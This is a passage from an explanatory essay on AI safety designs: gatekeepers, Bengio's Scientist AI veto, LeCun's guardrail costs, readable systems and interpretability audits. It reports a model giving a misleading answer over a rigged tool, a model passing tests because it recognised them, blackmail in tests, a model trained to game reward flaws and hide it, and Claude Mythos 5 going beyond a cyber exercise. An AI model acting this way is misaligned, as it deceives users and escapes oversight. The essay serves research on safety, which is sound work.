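The largest attempt to put this into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, started it. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

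ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this required, but it cancelled that part of the programme in late 2025. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without the programme's help.

ARIA soon changed its plan to try the gatekeeper in places such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a second round of funding for those applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But AI had advanced faster than expected, and ARIA no longer thought it plausible that developers would hold back high-risk models from open release. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded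 AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme is now building open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. One planned tool is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Another is a common language for describing systems that mix different kinds of behaviour, such as a water plant with continuous flows, on-off valves, random demand and a neural network controller. Ammann also wants better ways for people to inspect specifications and assumptions, because mistakes there are the most likely to go unnoticed once machines check the proofs.

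Neither ARIA's page nor the new thesis describes a working gatekeeper. The page's example of completed work is a project on medicine supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is still building and testing the AI tools with industrial partners.

The narrower scope makes sense because it is much easier to specify that a program must never reveal a password than that an AI must not harm society. The approach also has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where software with machine-checked proofs, including an operating system core called seL4, ran on a helicopter that can carry a crew and withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann is betting that AI can reduce the labour such proofs require, which has historically grown too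 fast as systems get larger. ARIA's 2026 funding call therefore sought teams to build and verify critical components, and other teams to attack them.

But the change also means that the programme, which ends in 2027, will probably not test the original idea of letting a powerful, general-purpose AI act only through a gatekeeper.

### Scientist AI and the power of veto

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, is pursuing another version of the idea called Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely events are and is meant to have no goals of its own. When another AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and ordinary software blocks it if that probability is above a limit.

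This design does not require a complete formal definition of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that people cannot list every unacceptable behaviour, so it treats different readings of a safety rule as competing hypotheses. The software blocks an action if, under any plausible reading, the action is too likely to break the rule.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to combine hypotheses that disagree. Suppose an AI proposes a new setting for a chemical plant, and two world models are consistent with the data. One has a weight of 0.9 and puts the probability of a leak at 0.001. The other has a weight of 0.1 and puts it at 0.2. (A model's weight is its probability given the data, which depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted events since.) The average probability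 of a leak is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

A limit of 0.01 therefore blocks the new setting, although the more likely model would have allowed it.

Bengio and colleagues compare the alternative to a committee in which one member has the correct theory but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others could outvote that member. If it instead adopts its members' highest risk estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. In the example, this rule puts the risk at 0.2, so it also blocks the action.

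A rule that took every model into account would never approve anything, so it has to exclude implausible ones. It ranks the models from most to least likely. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The table shows how the result changes with α and the pessimistic model's weight when the limit is 0.01.

| Weight of pessimistic model | Average | Worst plausible model, α = 0.005 | Worst plausible model, α = 0.2 |
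|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0209, block | 0.2, block | 0.001, allow |
| 0.01 | 0.003, allow | 0.2, block | 0.001, allow |

With a small α, the rule blocks the action even when the pessimistic model has a weight of only 0.01, but with a large α it excludes that model and is less cautious than the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the weight the true model had before any data came in, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the rule's estimate. For example, if the true model's starting weight is 0.1 and the designers accept a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.005. The guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidates.

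The cautious rule is particularly useful against an AI that tampers with its alarms. One theory might define harm as a leak, and another as a leak that the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. Averaging the theories might put most of the weight on the second and let the AI disconnect the sensors. With a small enough α, the cautious rule keeps both theories and blocks the disconnection if tampering counts as harmful under the first.

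The drawback is overcaution, as researchers found in a simulated game. A player chose among ten actions for up to 25 moves and learned which ones gave the highest rewards. To imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety, a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. The average prevented all explosions when the limit was strict, but allowed many when it was loose. The cautious rule rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and hardly any when α was close to 1. For values in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

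So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice. It started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a guarantee with 95 percent confidence would need an α below about 0.00005, and at that level the rule blocks nearly everything. A real system would have to consider vastly more hypotheses.

Even when each action is limited to a small risk, the risk accumulates over many actions. If every move carries a 10 percent risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 moves is 93 percent. At 1 percent per move, the chance is still 22 percent.

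### Training a predictor to have no goals

A predictor with hidden goals would be a poor safeguard because it could understate the danger of any action that served those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop such goals.

The first step is to change how the training data represents what people write. If someone posts online that a certain mushroom is safe to eat, the training data would record only that this person made the claim on that date. During training, the predictor must also estimate how likely it is that the mushroom is safe, as one possible explanation for the post. A user who later asks whether the mushroom is safe should then get an estimate of the facts rather than an imitation of what people tend to write. The paper lists what this conversion has to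 achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm.

They also forbid any feedback from the effects of the predictor's answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. This rules out training on users' approval and, less obviously, releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. If a forecast of a bank run frightened people into withdrawing their money, it would come true, and the developers would be selecting a predictor that causes bank runs. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training must not reward it for those effects.

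The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none. This matters when someone is already in danger, because a fixed limit of 1 percent would block all advice about a patient who has a 30 percent chance of dying without the system's answer. An answer that raised that risk to 31 percent would increase the odds by only about 5 percent, whereas one that raised a risk from 0.1 to 2 percent would multiply them by about 20.

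The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would be likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, the researchers imagine all the predictors that could result from random initial parameters and group them by their loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

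Predictors need to be grouped by loss because the rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks would not show that training avoids them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The researchers argue that even among equally accurate predictors, very few are dangerous, because serious harm would require many false reports of safety that fit together. They also argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. They support their claims about both numbers with arguments rather than measurements. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

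The theorem does not cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. For a guard, these errors may matter most. A predictor with no hidden goals could still approve a dangerous chemical process because nothing in its data indicated the danger.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop Scientist AI. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026. The first use will be as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that the same predictor could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin notes critics' worry that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to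 match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A guardrail that only judges other models' actions might avoid part of that problem, but it would still need to model those actions well enough to predict their effects.

### Guardrails inside the planner

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes building the limits into how a system chooses its actions. He set out the architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later called the approach "objective-driven AI". An objective-driven system evaluates whole sequences of actions, whereas a language model picks one token at a time. The system uses a world model to predict the result of a sequence, assigns that result a cost, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost.

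The task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. Guardrail costs measure how badly the result breaks safety conditions that the system cannot change by learning. For example, a household robot could fetch a cup in 10 seconds by passing close to a child, or in 18 seconds by going around. The task cost could be the time in seconds, and the guardrail cost could be penalty points for passing too close.

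| Route | Task cost | Total with a penalty of 5 | Total with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the child | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Around the child | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a penalty of 5, the robot passes close to the child. With a penalty of 10, it goes around, but it would take the short route again if the detour lasted 25 seconds. A guardrail cost is therefore a soft constraint, unless the designer makes it infinite or programs the planner to reject every plan that breaks the condition. Even then, the robot avoids only the violations its world model predicts.

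LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested the planning part in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained mainly on internet video and then on a small amount of robot footage. A robot arm used it to plan how to pick up and move objects to match a picture of the goal. The planner minimised the predicted distance from that goal, so the experiment provides evidence about planning with a learned world model but little about guardrail objectives. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models.

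### Limits that people can also read

Other researchers want to limit a system by making its working parts small enough to understand. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Such a system would solve problems as people do, through steps that people can follow, and would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses. Neural networks could carry out some steps, but the designers would keep these opaque parts as few and limited as possible.

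For example, a system that writes market reports might have one component that finds documents, another that copies out the sales figures, and ordinary code that compares them. If a figure in the report were wrong, a reviewer could find the step where the mistake arose. The designers could also rule out some behaviour in advance, since a component that can only copy figures cannot send an email. The proposal outlined a research programme and did not demonstrate such a system at a useful scale.

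*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) suggests using AI to write a readable system. A language model would begin with a simple program in ordinary code and propose one change at a time. Each change would have to pass automatic tests and review by both humans and AI. If a program for sorting job applications began to give women lower scores, a reviewer could find the responsible lines and delete them without retraining. Segerie and Gédéon want the code to be transparent but do not ask for a proof that it is safe, which they expect to be far harder to get.

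Their most encouraging precedent is the chess program Stockfish. Before it used any neural network, its developers raised its rating from about 2750 to 3530 while the code stayed at around 14,000 lines. But chess is an unusually favourable case, since developers can test any change by having the program play thousands of games. Stockfish has also used a neural network since 2020.

Segerie and Gédéon built a small prototype that recognises one category of flower, mostly daisies. Since plain code is poor at recognising images, they used several tiny neural networks, each with fewer than 1,000 parameters. Some detected petals, the disc at the centre of the flower, leaves or stems, and others combined the results. The system scored 76 percent on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. A single ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters scored 92 percent, so the readable version made three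 times as many mistakes. Usefully, Segerie and Gédéon could replace its petal detector with another they had trained separately, and the accuracy hardly changed. However, they had to sort the pieces of the training images by hand because AI models did it too unreliably.

The AI that writes the code would be opaque and possibly dangerous, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory and release only the code that passes review. They assume for now that it does not deliberately hide flaws. Their plan depends more on that assumption as AI writes more code. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that checking it has not kept up. Reviewing code has become a bigger obstacle to constructability, and writing enough of it may no longer be the main one.

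### What people would have to understand

All these proposals let some part of the system stay opaque, but they differ in which part.

| Proposal | What people must understand | What can stay opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | The specification, the world model and the program that checks proofs | The AI that acts and the AI that searches for proofs |
| Scientist AI | The description of harm, the limit, the blocking software and the training procedure | The AI that acts and the network inside the predictor |
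| Objective-driven AI | The guardrail costs and how they relate to the world model | The search for a plan and much of the world model |
| Cognitive emulation | Each step of the reasoning | Small components that carry out a step |
| Constructability | The finished code and any small networks in it | The AI that wrote the code |

Scientist AI seems to require people to read the least, since even its judgement of harm comes from an opaque network, but they have to trust that the training procedure produced an honest predictor. The stronger forms of guaranteed safe AI don't require that trust, but experts have to audit a world model that may be enormous.

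Objective-driven AI may need to be more interpretable than it first appears. LeCun's world models predict lists of learned numbers, like the hidden state of a language model, rather than pictures or sentences that a person could inspect. To penalise a robot for coming too close to a child, a designer has to know which of those numbers represent the child and the distance. The guardrail is only as good as this mapping between human concepts and the network's numbers.

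## The case for keeping opaque models and examining them

Many interpretability researchers look for that mapping inside already-trained networks rather than asking developers to build different ones. They expect the most capable systems to stay opaque, because training produces better representations of the world than people can write down. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers who built human knowledge into their programs made quick gains, but general methods that used more computation later outperformed those programs. Segerie and Gédéon's flower recogniser fits this pattern, since dividing the task into readable parts tripled the number of mistakes.

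The systems that most need oversight are the most capable language models, and all of those are opaque. Rule lists match complicated models at predicting re-arrest, but that task doesn't involve dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. A much weaker readable model might lack those abilities altogether, so studying it would be little help in understanding the model people were worried about. Tools for examining existing models can also help immediately, without developers having to accept a weaker product.

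This is a good reason to examine opaque models for as long as companies build them. Whether examination could justify trusting such a model depends on how well the tools work. Rudin's objection to imitations of a model does not settle that question, because the newer tools read the network's own hidden states.

### Splitting the hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the features that superposition mixes together. It learns a long list of directions, one for each feature, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

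squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

where λ sets how strongly to favour short descriptions.

Suppose the hidden state is (1.6, 1.2) and the autoencoder has learned three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). It could write the state as 1.6 × A + 1.2 × B, with a total strength of 2.8, or as 2 × C, with a total of 2. Both reproduce the state exactly, so the penalty on total strength favours C. To find out what C stands for, a researcher reads the passages where it is strongest. If they are mostly complaints about refunds, the researcher labels C "refund complaints".

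A plausible label is weak evidence, though. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values, and the trained ones did no better. Barez and colleagues also note that retraining an autoencoder on the same network from a different random start can produce different features. When it does, there is little reason to treat either set of features as the network's own concepts.

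Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it made significant mistakes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team measured progress by how accurately a sparse description could reconstruct the hidden state, without knowing how useful a given level of accuracy was. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data because people could read them. This was mostly false, in contrast to what Dimitriadis and colleagues found for additive models on tabular data. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

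### Tracing how a model reached one answer

Circuit tracing links features into an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at a particular answer. A simple estimate of a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by how fast the answer's logit rises as the feature gets stronger. If the strength is 4 and the logit rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated contribution is 2. This is approximate because a network's response to a large change is rarely proportional to its response to a small one.

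*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to solve the problem by running code, but they had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict.

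Someone reading only the transcript could not tell whether the model had set out to deceive the user. The attribution graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model processed the question, before the tool ran. The final answer depended on the tool's output, but more strongly on this early result. So the model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and stuck to it, which is less worrying than a plan to deceive, though the user still received a misleading report. Each graph covers only one of the millions of answers a deployed model gives.

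### Turning hidden states into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's hidden states in ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the hidden state as *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the information in *h*.

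This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. They then tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The finished autoencoders captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the hidden states, and a reader of the descriptions would not see the rest.

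The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model then produced a line about a mouse or a house.

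However, the descriptions often include invented details. One description of a passage on Korean history included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the passage, but there is no text to check when a description concerns the model's reasoning. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that one opaque model is describing another, and may describe thoughts that the other never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

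### What audits have found

These tools have been most useful for detecting when a model recognises a safety test. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the hidden state that corresponded to being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

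Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the model's hidden states for a prompt that mentions testing with those for a matched prompt that does not. This requires no sparse autoencoder or circuit. Subtracting a direction may also disturb the model in other ways, so 8 percent is not a reliable measure of how it would behave in real use, but it was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading.

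Natural language autoencoders produced similar warning signs about Opus 4.6. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. They counted 16 percent of transcripts as test-aware in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. The rate also changed in the expected direction when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

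Those rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises a test, because sampling 50 tokens can miss a great deal. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's own words did.

In a harder test, researchers planted a motive for an AI auditor to find. They trained a small Claude model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a reluctance to recommend doctors, from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The auditor had to work out what connected the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent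 without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time on a model that definitely had something to find. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoders added no benefit.

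In the most satisfying result, the researchers traced an ordinary fault to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A readable model might have made the fault easier to see, but the researchers found its cause without one.

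The amount of text the method generates limits how widely developers can use it. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Many audits involve longer transcripts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of those.

### Full understanding or useful tools

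Researchers who examine trained models disagree about the goal. The goal of ambitious interpretability is a complete account of how a network works. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues gave this programme its modern form in 2020, when they described networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits has a similar goal but uses networks trained to be easier to analyse. A complete account is attractive because it could reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for.

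Pragmatic interpretability judges a tool by whether it helps with a particular safety task. Its best-known advocate is Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and once hoped for a complete account of how models work. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods.

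The team now starts with a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, such as stopping a model from recognising tests. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's chain of thought, and develops something new only if those fail. (How closely a chain of thought matches the model's real reasoning is disputed.)

One reader of the DeepMind essay replied that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. Another reader answered that the great majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that looking inside a model takes extra work, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to outperform methods that never look inside. Research that fails to do so may stop, even if it teaches people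 something about the model.

Nanda's approach seems right for a developer deciding whether to release a model next month. But if he is right that a complete account of a model is unattainable, developers can use tools for examining opaque models to find faults, though not to show that none remain. That makes readable designs more attractive, if they can become capable enough to replace opaque models.

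### Rules that training teaches

Developers also try to limit what opaque models do by training them on rules written in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so that OpenAI's rules outrank those of a business using the model, which outrank a user's requests.

Developers can train models to follow such a document by having a model write conversations in which the rules matter, draft several replies to each, and rank the replies by how well they follow the rules. Training then makes the higher-ranked replies more likely. OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant policy in their reasoning before they answer.

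A rule that a model learns through training is a soft constraint, however strictly it is worded, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. If training reduced the chance of a forbidden action to one in a million per conversation, a billion conversations would still produce about a thousand such actions. Anthropic calls a few of its rules "hard constraints", including a ban on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, and means that no argument or instruction should override them. Control engineers would still class these rules as soft constraints, because the model can break them.

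Recent evidence fits this description. In one Anthropic experiment, training on documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its publicly released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

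Defenders of written rules can reply that the safeguards were off, and that no developer should rely on training alone. They can add that rules in ordinary language cover situations nobody knows how to specify formally, such as when honesty becomes cruelty. Both replies seem fair. Together they support using trained-in rules for judgement and separate barriers for the worst cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes such barriers, including restricted environments and classifiers that block some actions.

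### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is probably the most detailed argument so far that particular opaque models are safe enough to use. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent narrower misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

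METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

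This is a serious problem for the view that developers can build opaque models first and examine them afterwards. That view is most persuasive for the most capable models, but METR was reassured by limited capability. The reassurance may not last long. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

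One reply is that the October reviewers had limited information. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, so outside scrutiny is already getting deeper.

Another reply is that the tools may improve along with the models, since a natural language autoencoder is built from copies of the model it examines. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the most capable produced the most informative descriptions on four of five measures. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because some autoencoders were trained more than others. A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, and some of what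 it represents may be impossible to put into words.

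## Language models that predict through named concepts

Developers can choose a list of concepts in advance and make a language model's predictions pass through them, instead of examining an opaque model afterwards.

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its first stage turns the input into a score for each named concept, and its second stage uses only those scores to produce the answer. Suppose a company wants to sort customers' emails by urgency. The first stage might score an email 0.9 for "asks for a refund", 0.2 for "angry tone" and 0.8 for "mentions a deadline". If the second stage multiplies these scores by 1, 2 and 3 and adds the results, the urgency is 0.9 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 3.7. An employee who sees that the email doesn't mention a deadline can set that score to zero, and the urgency falls to 1.3.

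Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. One loss compares the model's concept scores with the concept labels, and another compares its predicted answer with the correct one.

The second stage can't use anything the concepts leave out. If the company sells medicines and its list has no concept for illness, an email from someone who collapsed after taking a pill may score the same as a complaint about packaging. Gao and colleagues report that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason.

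### An unlabelled channel beside the concepts

Later designs recover some of that accuracy by giving the second stage extra, unlabelled numbers. CB-LLM, which brought the bottleneck to large language models, includes such numbers.

The unlabelled channel may also carry information about the named concepts. If it records that an email asks for a refund, an employee who sets the refund score to zero may not change the answer. CB-LLM's designers therefore train a separate network to guess the concepts from the unlabelled channel, and train the channel to make those guesses fail. This removes information about the named concepts, but the channel still carries unlabelled information about everything the concept list leaves out.

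Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. A list can preserve distinctions that one score would lose, such as different senses of the same word, and also gives a person more to check.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has applied the idea on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it released the weights of Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built it.

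People could not have labelled that much text by hand, so the team automated the work. A language model tagged each of 44 million short passages with words and phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model had rated as incoherent. The language model then named and described the others, and the team merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained. Finally, a smaller model used these concepts to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

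A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also tested the concepts on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They recognised a concept in 55 percent of their responses, were unsure in 27 percent, and saw only noise in 17 percent. In a second test, people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but different concepts. The automatic names therefore seem at least as good as human ones, although the words behind a concept don't always have a clear meaning.

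For safety, the choice of concepts probably matters more than their names. About 33,600 of them describe the content of a passage, such as tenancy law or marine life. Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight are labels the team considers relevant to alignment. Reviewers can use content labels to see what the model is writing about. If they suspect deception, they also need to know why the model is writing it, and tags taken from ordinary documents offer little help.

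### Splitting a prediction exactly

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by predicting tokens that were randomly masked, or hidden, in its training text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is complete. It then starts the next block.

Guide Labs chose this method partly because it makes measuring which words in a prompt affected the output easier. A program can compare the model's output for the original prompt with its output when a word is replaced by a mask. Masks appear throughout Steerling's training, whereas blanking out a word for an ordinary language model creates an input unlike its training data. The concept module works with either kind of model.

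The module sits between the last layer and the output. It receives the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Steerling, and gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The module multiplies each embedding by its concept's activation and adds the results to get the known part of the hidden state.

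It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops during training. The residual is whatever remains after the module subtracts both parts from the hidden state:

hidden state = known part + unknown part + residual

To compute a token's logit, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by the token's weights and adds the products, as in the customer-service example. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying its parts and then adding them, so each logit also splits exactly into three parts. The known part splits further into one contribution for each concept.

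Suppose the text so far is "The shoes split after a week, so the shop gave me a", and the model is scoring "refund" as the next token. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Component | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: customer refunds | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Known concept: retail shopping | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Known concept: footwear | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
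| All unknown concepts | | | 1.0 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The footwear concept has a negative contribution because it makes other words, such as "blister", more likely. If an operator sets the refund concept to zero and changes nothing else, the logit for "refund" falls from 4.0 to 1.9. That would divide the odds of "refund" by about eight if the other tokens' logits stayed the same.

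The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The sum would be exact even if the known concepts had random embeddings, so it doesn't show that the split is informative. That depends on how the model learned the split.

### The four training losses

The first loss is the usual one for predicting hidden tokens, and it keeps the model fluent.

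The second, the concept loss, trains the activations to match the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, but the model produces an activation at every token, so the training program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. If a concept's activations at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is 0.45 if the passage has the label and 1.02 if it does not.

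The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones miss. Suppose a hidden state is (1.0, 0.5) and the correctly labelled concepts account for (0.7, 0.1). The target for the unknown concepts is the difference, (0.3, 0.4). If they produce (0.3, 0.2), the squared error is 0.04 and the missing 0.2 ends up in the residual.

The fourth loss, for independence, penalises correlation between the unknown and known parts. It has the same purpose as the contest in CB-LLM but detects only linear relationships.

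Two further measures make predictions depend more on the concepts. Training sometimes removes the residual at random, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. It also replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones, always at first and then less often, because early predictions are unreliable. If the output layer received bad predictions, the model might learn to use a concept's activation to carry other information, a problem known as leakage.

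### How much the named concepts explain

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from the concept module with a quantity it calls concept contribution:

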